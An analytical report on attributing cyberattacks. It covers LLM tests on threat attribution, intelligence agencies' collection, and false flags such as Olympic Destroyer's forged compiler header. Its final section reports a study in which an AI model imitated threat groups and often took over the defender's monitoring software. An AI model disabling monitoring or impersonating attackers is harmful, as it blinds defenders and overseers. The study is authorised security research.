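Microsoft first gave the group behind the WhisperGate malware a temporary label, DEV-0586. In 2023 it named the group Cadet Blizzard and linked it to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. CrowdStrike noticed within days that the malware resembled NotPetya, an earlier weapon of the GRU group Sandworm, but in March 2022 CrowdStrike publicly described a different group, Ember Bear. The security company ESET attributed WhisperGate to Sandworm with varying degrees of confidence, as Adamov and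 Carlsson had in earlier research.

In September 2024 US prosecutors unsealed charges over WhisperGate against a Russian civilian and five members of GRU Unit 29155, which is better known for assassinations and sabotage. Ember Bear and Cadet Blizzard are both names for this unit's hackers. Analysts who had attributed WhisperGate to Sandworm, which is Unit 74455, had the right agency but the wrong unit. That might be accurate enough for a government considering sanctions against Russia, but a prosecutor would need to identify the correct unit.

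Adamov and Carlsson then ran the technical evidence through eight standard machine-learning programs trained on ten groups. The result was Sandworm for five programs and Ember Bear, the correct answer, for three. A neural network gave Sandworm a probability of 92%, while another method, naive Bayes, gave Ember Bear the same probability. Naive Bayes treats all clues as independent, which tends to push its probabilities towards 0% or 100%, so its correct answer here is not a reason to trust its high probabilities.

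### Language models as investigators

Adamov and Carlsson also gave the evidence to ChatGPT 4o and asked for the five most likely attackers. It ranked Sandworm first, at 80%, and did not list Ember Bear. The five percentages added up to 330%, so they could not be the probabilities that each group was the one responsible. After the researchers added intelligence reports about Ember Bear, ChatGPT ranked that group first, at 85%. Adamov and Carlsson concluded that AI can solve the attribution problem with proper fine-tuning. But ChatGPT's second answer started from the premise that the data was associated with Ember Bear, so the test shows little about whether ChatGPT could have identified the group from the evidence.

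*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) describes a larger test of three models on 350 threat reports. These models were also overconfident, gave inconsistent answers and performed poorly on reports of realistic length. Giving them examples or further training helped only partly.

*AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) got better results by letting models search a library of 2,199 threat reports. It tested them on 30 other reports, chosen to postdate the models' training data, with web search switched off so the models could not look up the answers. GPT-4o, the best model at naming groups, identified the right group in 63% of cases and the right country in 87%. With only 30 reports, the true success rate for groups could plausibly be between 45% and 78%. The scoring was also generous, because one correct answer in three attempts counted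 as a success.

Some of the errors were confusions between groups from the same country, such as Russia's APT28 and APT29 or North Korea's Lazarus and Kimsuky. The task was easier than a real investigation because the evidence came from finished reports whose writers had already decided which traces belonged together.

Scores vary widely from one test to another. In *CyLens* (2025), ChatGPT-4o identified the attacker 40% of the time, while two small models trained for security work did so 80% and 84% of the time. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 was 89% accurate at linking activity to a known attacker but 71% accurate at attributing whole campaigns. One common error was treating a widely available tool as a sign of a particular group.

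All of these models are now out of date, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes, but better reasoning cannot replace missing evidence. If two groups share a tool and the victim's logs are gone, a stronger model should answer that it cannot tell the groups apart, which most of these tests would count as wrong.

### Who decides what the right answer is?

The "correct" answers in nearly all these tests come from earlier attributions, as they did for Mandiant's program for matching clusters. Rani and Shukla, for example, treated the group named in each company's report as the true attacker. If 10% of these labels are wrong, a program that always agrees with the analysts will score 100%, higher than the 90% scored by a program that is always right.

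Agreement between datasets is only weak evidence that their labels are correct. Williams and colleagues found that two malware collections shared 514 samples, and that the labels matched for 99% of them. This makes clerical errors unlikely, but the labels in both collections may have come from the same published reports.

Indictments and leaks can be used to partly check technical attributions. Prosecutors may have evidence that security companies lack, such as seized accounts. But they may also have relied on the companies' reports, and if the accused stay in Russia, a court is unlikely to test the evidence.

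A leak supported the attribution of WhisperGate to Unit 29155 but cast doubt on whether the indictment named the right civilian. The civilian charged was Amin Stigal, a 22-year-old from Chechnya. In 2025 the news outlet The Insider gained access to logs from an unprotected GRU server and reported that his father, Timur, was actually running the operations.

Adamov and Carlsson blame the leak on GRU coordinators with no IT experience. More careful attackers are less likely to leave such a server open, so investigators will have fewer chances to check their attributions in those cases.

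## What do intelligence agencies add, and how is a judgement reached?

Intelligence agencies can collect evidence from the attackers themselves, while private investigators mostly work with what the attackers leave behind. An agency can intercept the calls and emails of the people who ordered an operation, break into the computers of those who carried it out, or recruit someone who knows them. Police and prosecutors can also compel a hosting company to reveal who rented a server, where the customer logged in from and how they paid, whereas a security company can usually only ask for this information.

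Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources available to an investigation its aperture. A wide aperture helps most with questions of motive and responsibility, because malware rarely reveals who wanted it used. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions, discovered in 1998, into the US Defense Department, NASA, universities and other targets. Defense Department intelligence staff combined the FBI's forensic data with intercepts and reports from human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. The evidence from outside the breached networks let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

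Human sources often know more about an organisation than about a particular intrusion. Jang Sae-yul, a former North Korean army programmer, described the country's hacking unit, Bureau 121, in The New York Times' *N.S.A. Breached North Korean Networks Before Sony Attack, Officials Say* (2015). He had heard from friends that each of its groups targeted one country or region. But he had served in a different unit and defected in 2007, so he could not know who had attacked a given company years later.

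### Spying on other spies

An agency can also tap another country's spying operation, which is called fourth-party collection. *Walking in your enemy's shadow* (Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, 2017) describes first-party collection as what an agency gathers itself, second-party collection as what its allies share, and third-party collection as what comes through telecoms and internet companies, whether or not they cooperate willingly.

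Suppose Agency B has infected a ministry's computers and is sending the documents to a rented server. Agency A can copy the traffic in transit, which leaves no trace on the server but is useful only if A can break B's encryption. A can also break into the server and forward everything that arrives to itself. This is riskier, but it also lets A record B's operators when they log in, collect their tools, and hide code in the stolen files that alerts A when B's staff open them.

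In *Is there fifth party collection?*, a leaked internal discussion from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, an employee recalls that the agency once had almost no access to North Korea. It got into South Korea's hacking programme, found that the South Koreans had infected the computers of some North Korean officials, and copied the data from the points where it left those computers. Some of the targets were North Korean hackers. The NSA then stepped up its own efforts against the North because it did not want to depend on a service it did not trust, and the South Korean material helped it get in.

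Outsiders rarely see evidence of this practice. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, who then worked at the security company Kaspersky Lab, describe one possible example. Kaspersky obtained a copy of the disk of a server used by an espionage group called NetTraveler and found a backdoor on it. The group already controlled the server and had no need for a backdoor, so the researchers think someone else installed it to watch the group or take the data it had stolen, though they could not tell who.

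A victim's records would show data going to Agency B's server, but not that Agency A was copying it there.

### The Dutch inside Cozy Bear

The best-known account of an agency watching attackers at work is *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, which de Volkskrant published in January 2018 after an investigation with the television programme Nieuwsuur. It is about Cozy Bear, the group that Mandiant called APT29.

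In the summer of 2014, hackers from the Dutch intelligence service AIVD got into a computer network in a university building near Red Square in Moscow. The hacking group Cozy Bear worked there, usually about ten people at a time. The Dutch also gained access to a security camera in the corridor that recorded everyone who entered the group's room. They compared the pictures with those of known Russian spies and concluded that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, led the group. The AIVD thus had evidence about which machines the group used, who worked there and which organisation was responsible.

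In November 2014 the Dutch saw the group prepare to attack the US State Department and warned the NSA's liaison officer in The Hague. The intruders got into the department's unclassified network, and FBI and NSA teams fought them for 24 hours. The Dutch told the Americans which servers the intruders were using to control their malware. Each time the Americans cut off access to one, the intruders tried to connect again. The Americans eventually expelled them, but the intruders had already used the department's network to send a deceptive email to someone at the White House. That person entered a password on a fake website, which let the group into the White House network.

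A year after they gained access, the Dutch watched the group break into the Democratic Party's systems and alerted the Americans again. The United States took months to realise what the warning meant.

The newspaper's account relies on six anonymous American and Dutch sources. The AIVD declined to comment, and the Dutch interior minister would not address the report, according to AP. The Independent noted that US officials had already told The Washington Post that an unnamed Western ally had hacked the Russians' computers and cameras. The two accounts match, but they may share sources. The newspaper probably goes too far in claiming that the Dutch access explains why the US agencies were certain about the Democratic Party hack. Those agencies blamed the release of the stolen emails on the GRU, a different Russian service from the one the Dutch were watching.

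The Dutch services had access for between one and two and a half years. Attackers change their methods often, and even a new firewall can end such access. American officials' remarks to the press about a "western ally" angered the Dutch services, which became more cautious about sharing intelligence.

### Sony and the evidence nobody could check

On 24 November 2014 a group calling itself Guardians of Peace began destroying data at Sony Pictures, which was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a CIA plot to kill North Korea's leader. The attack left thousands of computers unusable, and the group published stolen company data.

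The FBI blamed the North Korean government only 25 days later. Its statement, which the U.S. Department of Justice published as *Update in Sony Investigation*, gave three reasons. The malware used against Sony resembled earlier North Korean malware. Internet addresses linked to North Korea had communicated with addresses written into the Sony malware. The tools were also similar to those used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in 2013. The FBI withheld the rest of its evidence to protect its sources.

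Many outside experts were unconvinced. Schneier (2014), in *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, called the published evidence circumstantial, easy to fake and even easier to misread. Critics also pointed out that the addresses in the malware belonged to public relay servers that anyone could use. Slate (2015) replied that the FBI had never denied this, and suspected that the bureau also had surveillance of traffic between the relays and North Korea.

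The doubters disagreed about how sophisticated the attack was. *Doubts remain on North Korea role in Sony attack* (2014) reports that John Dickson, a former US air force intelligence officer, thought North Korea lacked the skills for it. Schneier saw nothing in the attack sophisticated enough to suggest a government.

In January 2015 FBI director James Comey said the Sony attackers had sometimes connected directly, from addresses that only North Koreans used. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI head details evidence that North Korea was behind Sony hack* (2015) quotes him as saying that his critics "don't have the facts that I have".

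Eleven days later The New York Times reported what some of those facts might be. The NSA had begun to break into North Korean networks in 2010, with help from South Korea and other allies. It had gone in through the Chinese networks that connect North Korea to the outside world and through connections in Malaysia that North Korean hackers favoured. It had then tried to place tracking software on many of the hackers' computers. Officials said this evidence had been critical in persuading President Obama to accuse North Korea.

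The same access had not produced a warning. Two officials said the NSA should have been able to see the first deceptive emails to Sony in early September, but the emails did not look unusual. The intruders stole an administrator's login and spent two months mapping the company's systems. In early November James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, had dinner in Pyongyang with the general he later held responsible for overseeing the attack. Clapper did not mention Sony. After the attack, investigators knew which of the many earlier events mattered.

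eWeek noted that doubts persisted even after the report. The report's sources were anonymous, and some were officials whose government had an interest in being believed. The case became much stronger in 2018, when US prosecutors published a detailed criminal complaint against a North Korean programmer over the Sony attack and others. The complaint included evidence from email and social media accounts, which prosecutors had obtained through their legal powers.

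### Comparing rival explanations

Schneier warned that investigators can pick out the clues that support a story they already believe. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this. Analysts list every plausible explanation, ask how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and concentrate on evidence that is hard to reconcile with some of them. Evidence that fits all the explanations equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not help analysts choose between them, however much of it there is.

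Schneier's essay offers five explanations of the Sony attack. The ratings below are a rough illustration based on the public evidence.

| Explanation | Malware resembles North Korean tools | Direct connections from North Korean addresses | Threats about the film came only after press speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government operation | Expected | Expected | Somewhat surprising |
| North Koreans acting on their own | Expected | Possible | Possible |
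| Outsiders who read about the film in the press | Only if they copied code | Only if they faked them | Expected |
| Sony insider or former employee | Only if they copied code | Only if they faked them | Possible |
| Outsiders first, North Korea later | Depends on who supplied the malware | Expected | Expected |

If Comey was right that only North Koreans used the addresses, the direct connections are strong evidence against the outsider and insider theories. They do little to show whether the government ran the operation from the start, took it over later, or had North Koreans acting without its orders. An agency that had been watching the hackers' computers since September could have seen who first broke in, and an intercepted order could show that the government was in charge. Schneier suggested that the NSA might have recorded calls about the plan, or even Kim Jong-un's approval.

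### What a leak showed about a contractor

Leaks occasionally give the public the kind of evidence that normally only agencies have. In February 2024 someone posted more than 500 internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on the software-sharing site GitHub. They included contracts, product brochures and staff chats. The company's customers included Chinese police and state security offices.

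In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. They alleged that the company charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked. They also alleged that it hacked some victims on its own initiative, then sold or tried to sell the data to at least 43 offices of the police and the Ministry of State Security. The US Justice Department linked i-Soon to several names that security companies had given to threat groups, including Aquatic Panda, RedHotel and Charcoal Typhoon.

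A group with one set of habits may have dozens of customers. Mandiant argued that APT1's choice of victims matched the interests of one army unit. That argument would be much weaker for a contractor like i-Soon, whose victims reflect what many offices want to buy. If the company stole data first and looked for a buyer afterwards, perhaps no official ordered the intrusion.

### The Q model

Rid and Buchanan designed their Q model to help investigators combine such different kinds of evidence. The Q stands partly for "questions", which the model arranges on three levels.

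- **Tactical:** how did the intrusion work? Technical analysts study the method of entry, the malware and the servers.
- **Operational:** what kind of operation was it, and what kind of attacker could have run it? Analysts combine the technical findings with other intelligence and the political situation, and develop competing explanations.
- **Strategic:** who was responsible, and why? Senior analysts and officials judge the motive, the significance and the possible response.

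An investigation does not have to start at the tactical level. The Dutch already knew who Cozy Bear was when they warned the State Department, and the technical work at the department came afterwards.

People at each level depend on summaries from the others, so errors can pass upwards unnoticed. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators tracing the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to a few Shia activists in Saudi Arabia. Officials who distrust the Shia minority might assume, without evidence, that Iran had directed the activists. Senior officials should therefore ask what else could explain the findings and, if the stakes are high enough, have a second team repeat the analysis.

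Communication is a separate stage in the model, represented by the tail of the Q. Publishing the findings lets outsiders test them and helps other organisations defend themselves. It may also produce new evidence, because attackers react. After Mandiant's report on APT1, the activity it described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until almost 160 days after publication. The operators of Careto, a Spanish-language espionage campaign, dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. A slow shutdown may indicate that a large bureaucracy had to approve it.

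Rid and Buchanan's claim that attribution "is what states make of it" means that governments decide how much money, time and political capital to spend on identifying the attacker, usually according to the damage, and when the answer is good enough to act on. Both decisions are political, but the attacker's identity is a matter of fact, and a government can still accuse the wrong party.

They also argue that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. Private researchers have sometimes got very far without secret sources. In 2014 CrowdStrike linked a hacker known as "cpyy" to a Chinese army building in Shanghai, partly through photographs in his online album. The argument is plausible for more careful attackers, who do not post such pictures, but it is hard to test because agencies do not publish a record of their mistakes.

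### What "high confidence" means

*Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017) defines the three levels of confidence that US agencies assign to their judgements. High confidence generally means a judgement rests on high-quality information from multiple sources, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or from doubtful sources.

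A confidence level is different from a probability. Suppose analysts start with even odds that a certain government was behind an intrusion. In one case, a single informant's report is four times as likely if the government did it, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. In another, two independent sources each double the odds, which also gives 80%. If a source then proves worthless, the probability falls to 50% in the first case but only to 67% in the second. Analysts could reasonably have more confidence in the second judgement, although the evidence first gave 80% in both cases.

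The 2017 assessment combined the work of the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. All three had high confidence that President Putin had ordered an influence campaign aimed at the 2016 election, and that the Russian government had developed a clear preference for Donald Trump. They also agreed that Putin had wanted to improve Trump's chances by discrediting Hillary Clinton, but the CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgement and the NSA had moderate confidence. The agencies disagreed about how well the evidence supported a claim about motive, which is the kind of claim likely to be most uncertain under the Q model.

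The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* examined this difference and found it justified. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), ordered by the agency's new director, John Ratcliffe, re-examined the same judgement. According to TRT World, the reviewers criticised the rushed schedule and the heavy involvement of agency heads, which they said had impeded rigorous analysis of this judgement in particular. They still called the overall assessment defensible and, according to The Japan Times, found no reason to retract the claim about Putin's aims.

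## How do attackers make others look guilty?

To shift blame onto someone else, attackers can plant misleading traces, claim the attack under an invented name, use another group's tools, or take over another group's servers. This is called a false flag, and if it succeeds, investigators suspect the wrong party. Most attackers only try to hide, by connecting through relay networks and deleting logs, which leaves investigators without a suspect if it works. For instance, the North Korean IT workers of 2025 used false or stolen identities to get hired, not to make another government look guilty.

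A narrower definition of the term, quoted by Strategic Study India (2018), requires the attacker to impersonate another real actor, because a victim who retaliates will then hit that actor. By this standard, "Guardians of Peace", the name used in the Sony attack, was only a cover, since nobody had heard of such a group before.

Two attackers may also share a tool without intending to deceive anyone. The Cipher Brief noted that the attacks on Saudi Aramco in 2012 and Sony in 2014 both used a disk-wiping tool called RawDisk, although investigators mostly blame Iran for the first and North Korea for the second.

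### Planted traces and borrowed malware

The simplest false flags are a few words of text. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016) collected examples from their work at Kaspersky in *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks*. One was in Duqu 2.0, a spying program that its makers had used against Kaspersky itself. Part of the program switched on when it received the text "ugly.gorilla", the nickname of the APT1 hacker. But Duqu 2.0 was clearly built from an older program whose source code APT1 would have had to obtain, and other evidence also pointed away from APT1. The nickname might have fooled a response team that only searched for it online.

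In 2015, attackers in Peru signed their malware with a stolen certificate that had also been used for Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. A valid certificate helps malware pass as legitimate software, but this one had expired in 2010. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade could think of no reason to use it except to implicate Stuxnet's makers. They did not know how the attackers had got the certificate.

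Planted traces do not have to point to anyone in particular. The makers of Cloud Atlas, a set of spying tools, left Arabic text and the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen" in the BlackBerry version and Hindi text in the Android version. They also sent traffic through hijacked home routers, mostly in South Korea. Some of the text may have come from borrowed code, but investigators still had to spend time on each clue.

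Turla, a group that researchers widely link to Russia, went further in November 2012. It noticed that a European victim had called in investigators, who had left the infected system online. Before removing its own malware, Turla installed Quarian, a rare Chinese program that contacted servers in Beijing. Turla did not control those servers, so it could not use the program to spy. The investigators spent many hours tracing Quarian and assumed that a Chinese group was responsible, while Turla withdrew. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade did not publish the technical evidence for this account, so outsiders cannot check it.

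### Olympic Destroyer: a forged compiler record

On 9 February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disabled thousands of computers during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Display screens and Wi-Fi failed, and visitors could not print their tickets.

Security companies soon found clues in the Olympic Destroyer malware that pointed to different attackers. According to Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, Intezer reported links to Chinese groups, while Cisco's Talos team saw similarities to NotPetya. Recorded Future found small overlaps with code used by North Korea's Lazarus Group. Its report *False Flags From Olympic Destroyer* says the discovery of Chinese code in the same malware quickly made the company's lead analyst suspect a false flag.

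Kaspersky then found what looked like proof against Lazarus. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden record, the Rich header, to most programs they build. It lists the tools used and how many components each produced. The header in the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files was identical to the one in a known Lazarus program, and Kaspersky had never seen it in any other file.

The analysts doubted that Lazarus was responsible because the attack did not fit its habits. Lazarus protected its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters and never stored them in the program, whereas Olympic Destroyer contained its own password, "123". North Korea also had little apparent reason to sabotage a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending.

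So the analysts compared the header with the program itself, as Securelist explained in a second article. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming tools. But the wiper referred to a system file that did not exist when that version came out, and it had start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. The analysts rebuilt the wiper's code with the 2010 version to see what an authentic header would look like.

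| | Header in the wiper | Header after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Main tools listed | Visual Studio 6 | Visual Studio 2010 |
| Components from C code | 11 | 58 |
| Components from C++ code | 3 | 14 |

The attackers had evidently copied the header from the Lazarus program, but they seem to have forgotten to do so once. On the day of the attack, someone in France uploaded another copy of the wiper to a malware-scanning service. This copy had a genuine header and no longer waited 60 minutes before shutting computers down. Its timestamp was 10:42, which suggests the attackers had built it in a hurry after the first computers failed.

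Kaspersky showed that the evidence against Lazarus was forged, but not who forged it. The attackers used a VPN service and a hosting company that APT28, a Russian group, had also used. Kaspersky thought that APT28 might be responsible, or that someone might be framing APT28 too.

US prosecutors officially attributed the attack to the GRU in October 2020, when they charged six officers of its Unit 74455, known as Sandworm. The indictment alleges that the conspirators analysed samples of Lazarus malware in the months before the attack in order to imitate it. It also dates the wiper's release at one IT company to about 7:42 p.m. Korean time, or 10:42 GMT. This is the same minute as the timestamp on the forgotten copy, assuming the timestamp is in GMT.

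Prosecutors also said the motive was retaliation for the ban on Russia's Olympic team over doping. But they said the officers had begun preparing deceptive emails about a month before the ban.

The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) reached the same conclusion with high confidence, putting the probability at 95% or more. It also said the unit had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Neither government published its evidence for how the officers had prepared the disguise. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) notes that the charges are only accusations until a court has tested them.

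### Invented activists and criminals

An attacker can make others look guilty by inventing a persona, without forging technical evidence. In April 2015 intruders took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for about three hours and put the logo of the "CyberCaliphate" on its website and Facebook page. Under this invented name, they claimed to belong to Islamic State. The claim seemed plausible because jihadists had attacked the magazine Charlie Hebdo and a kosher supermarket in Paris three months earlier. The interior minister said the evidence suggested an act of terror, and Paris prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation the next day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *French television network hacked by IS-linked group*.

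The head of France's cybersecurity agency, Guillaume Poupard, was more careful. "We might be surprised," he said the day after the attack. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *France TV cyberattack probe focusing on Russian hackers* (2015) reported that by 10 June investigators suspected Russian hackers. The security company FireEye had found that the site on which the CyberCaliphate published data from TV5Monde shared a block of internet addresses with known APT28 servers. France did not formally blame the GRU until ten years after the attack, in the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025).

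The CyberCaliphate had also sent death threats to five American military wives in February 2015. The Associated Press' *Russian Threatened American Military Wives By Posing As IS Hackers* linked the threats to APT28 through a list of 4,700 email accounts that the group had targeted. APT28 had been trying to break into the women's mailboxes around the time of the threats. When the reporters contacted the women three years later, many still believed that Islamic State sympathisers had threatened them, although experts had long since connected the CyberCaliphate to Russia.

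New personas often fail to convince because they have no history. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade observed that Lazarus used a new activist group for each of several attacks, and that none of these groups existed before or after its attack. Because there was nobody to investigate or question, attention soon turned to North Korea. The CyberCaliphate was more convincing because it staged smaller attacks first, including hijacking the US Central Command's Twitter account.

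Investigators can also reach the wrong conclusion because they suspect a false flag. Many researchers thought Iran was behind the Yemen Cyber Army, which published stolen Saudi documents in 2015. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade proposed APT28 instead, but acknowledged that they had no solid proof. Their evidence included the group's use of a hosting company and a block of IP addresses that APT28 also favoured, but unrelated customers often share both.

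States also pose as criminals. In June 2017 NotPetya locked computers around the world and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, like the existing ransomware program Petya. According to the US indictment, Unit 74455 had designed it so that victims could not recover their files even if they paid. Real extortionists would have little reason to do this, because victims stop paying once they learn that paying does not restore their files.

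### Turla inside an Iranian operation

In October 2019 the NSA (2019) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described how Turla had taken over part of an Iranian espionage operation. The British agency had published warnings in 2017 and 2018 that Turla was using two spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus. Further analysis showed that the tools were very likely Iranian.

Turla first tried the tools on victims it had already broken into with its own malware, then used them on new ones. It also looked for a hidden access program that the Iranians had left on web servers. A log file recovered from one victim showed that Turla had scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for it, marking hits "MAY BE SHELL". When it found the program, Turla used it to get into the network and install more tools.

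Turla then broke into the Iranian hackers' own systems and copied lists of their victims, passwords, program code and recordings of what the operators typed. It also used an Iranian control panel to order infected computers to download Turla's malware. It was thus both practising fourth-party collection and using the other service's access for new intrusions.

Investigators distinguished Turla from a group of Iranian hackers partly by the order of connections. On some computers, someone using an address associated with the Iranians had installed the tool, and servers associated with Turla connected to it later. Turla also scanned for the Iranians' hidden programs, which was evidence against a partnership, since a partner could have asked where they were. The agencies concluded that the Iranians almost certainly did not know what Turla was doing.

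The agencies described the operation as a way for Turla to reach more victims and did not say that Turla wanted to frame Iran, so it may not have been a false flag in the strict sense. It could still mislead victims as a false flag would. Computer Weekly reported that Turla's attacks looked Iranian and that the investigation took two years. Conversely, anyone who had learned from the first warnings that Neuron belonged to Turla might have blamed Russia for an Iranian intrusion.

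In the 510-day BRICKSTORM intrusion, which lasted until September 2025, it is similarly unclear whether the intruders used someone else's hidden access tool or returned through their own.

### Which traces are easiest to forge?

Claims of responsibility are the easiest to forge, since anyone who controls a victim's website can post one there under any name. Language settings, timestamps and words in malware are only slightly harder to fake. The attacker controls all of these and can check the result before using it.

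Malware code is harder to imitate, but an attacker can use another group's actual program instead, as Turla did with Quarian.

Evidence outside the victim's network is generally harder to forge. To make it look as if another group rented a server, a forger would need to match old registration records, payments and connections that other companies have stored. The forger cannot access most of these records and may not know that some exist. Private investigators often cannot access them either.

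Habits are also difficult to copy, because they show in hundreds of small decisions over months. A forger has to keep up the imitation even when something goes wrong, and one contradiction is enough to make investigators suspicious. If a forger has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 independent details right, the chance of getting them all right is 36% (0.95²⁰). AI may make such imitation easier.

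### What forgery does to the odds

The possibility of forgery weakens even authentic evidence. In the earlier example, a private tool and matching working hours raised the probability that a certain group was responsible from about 5% to 82%. The group used the tool in 60% of its intrusions, and others used it in 2% of theirs.

Now suppose that another 10% of other attackers would plant the tool to frame the group. The tool would then appear in about 12% of intrusions by others:

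- Private tool: 0.6 ÷ 0.12 = 5, so the odds become 1/20 × 5 = 0.25 to 1, or 20%
- Working hours: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to 1, or about 43%

The investigators have found exactly the same evidence, but the group is now more likely innocent than guilty.

A rarer tool would hardly strengthen the evidence. Even if other attackers used it only to frame the group, the ratio could not exceed 0.6 ÷ 0.10 = 6. A trace as rare as the header in Olympic Destroyer would be almost conclusive if nobody forged traces, but when attackers may forge them, its value depends mainly on how many would copy it.

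The probability falls further, to 22%, if the forgers also imitate the group's working hours. Suppose the hours fit 90% of the group's intrusions and 30% of other attackers' (the ratio of 3), and that forgers match them as often as the group does. The tool and the hours then appear together in 54% of the group's intrusions (0.6 × 0.9) and 9.6% of everyone else's (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.10 × 0.9), for a combined ratio of about 5.6. The working hours add almost nothing because most of the outsiders with the tool are forgers who copied both.

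Nobody knows what share of attackers forge traces, and it surely varies by the kind of trace. Attackers can copy only the traces they know about, and they learn about more from every published report on a group's malware. A trace that investigators have kept secret is therefore stronger evidence of who was responsible than an equally rare one they have published.

Evidence that a trace is forged usually helps the party the trace implicates. Lazarus would not have needed to copy its own header onto the wiper. It could have done so as a double bluff, hoping that someone would expose the forgery and clear Lazarus, but Kaspersky thought this unlikely because attackers can't predict how closely researchers will look.

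### Do false flags work?

US officials thought little of the GRU's attempts to blame others. In *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*, the head of the Justice Department's national security division called NotPetya's ransomware disguise a false flag and said the attempt to blame North Korea for the Olympic attack had "also failed". The usual explanation for such failures is that keeping a disguise consistent takes too much work. Even a unit that had studied Lazarus's malware for months left a header that did not match the program, and then forgot to include the forgery in a later copy.

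The known false flags are a biased sample because, as The Cipher Brief observed, one that succeeds in framing someone does not look like a false flag. If ten have been exposed, attackers may have tried ten times and always failed, or tried 100 times and succeeded in 90. Successful ones would appear in the records as ordinary attributions, and possibly as correct answers in the tests of attribution programs.

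The exposed cases suggest that deception is more likely to last when an attack gets little scrutiny. Several companies and governments examined Olympic Destroyer, and Kaspersky had access to an affected server. The team that investigated Quarian in 2012 was looking at a single victim, and it believed the false trail. The argument that false flags rarely work is therefore fairly strong for famous attacks that many investigators study, but much weaker for a quiet intrusion that one company investigates with incomplete logs.

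Many attackers do not need the deception to last, because victims and governments make many of their decisions in the first days, when they know least. Turla needed only enough time to withdraw. The CyberCaliphate drew headlines and a terrorism investigation within a day. Britain did not publicly blame the GRU for NotPetya until eight months after the attack, or for the Olympic attack until two years and eight months after it.

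A false flag can also be useful after investigators have seen through it, because an attacker can make people doubt an accusation without convincing them that someone else is guilty. Robert Dannenberg, a former CIA division chief, told The Cipher Brief that such operations are generally about "muddying the water".

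## Are attacks run by AI harder to attribute?

Attackers who use AI are harder to recognise by their habits or apparent skill, but they may leave a new kind of evidence in the records of the company that provides the model. Attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no such evidence. Rented servers, stolen credentials and operators' mistakes can still expose either kind.

### One model posing as five groups

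Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, tested how well an AI model could imitate known threat groups. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on MITRE's public pages about five state-linked groups. The model then attacked two practice networks, called cyber ranges, while another AI agent defended them. One range resembled a company's network. The other represented a healthcare provider and a government agency, with stronger barriers between its parts. The 20 experiments covered every combination of the five groups, two ranges and two defending models.

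The attackers broke into the company network all ten times but made almost no progress on the other range. The table shows how many of the techniques they used on the company network appear in the profile of the group they were imitating.

| Group imitated | Techniques observed | In the group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
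| Sandworm | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the imitations could plausibly pass for the real groups, and that attribution based on TTPs is collapsing. The percentages are not enough to show this, because many groups share techniques. If 30 of the 41 techniques in the first row were also in APT28's profile, an analyst would have little reason to suspect APT29 rather than APT28. It would also help to know how closely real intrusions by APT29 match its profile.

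Other results from the study suggest that the imitations were poor. All 20 attacks began with the same scanning and password guessing. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the model took over the defender's own monitoring software, which none of the five groups usually does. Each attack used only 4% to 34% of the relevant techniques in the profile of the group being imitated. The researchers call the result "too generic" to tell the groups apart, and generic behaviour can hide an attacker without implicating another group.

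The imitations also lacked custom malware, encrypted control channels and any attempt to destroy evidence. A practice network has no payment records or earlier victims for investigators to examine. Nobody in the study tried to identify the attackers. The defenders were AI agents told to protect the network, and the researchers took the techniques from complete logs of both sides, which real investigators never have. The study therefore does not show that human analysts would be fooled.

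Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies AI security tools, and one works for CYBER RANGES, which provided the practice networks. Both companies could benefit from alarm about AI attackers, though the paper declares no competing interests. Its results support a narrower claim, that anyone with a capable model can now reproduce many of a group's published techniques without much expertise. This makes TTPs even weaker evidence than they already were by themselves.

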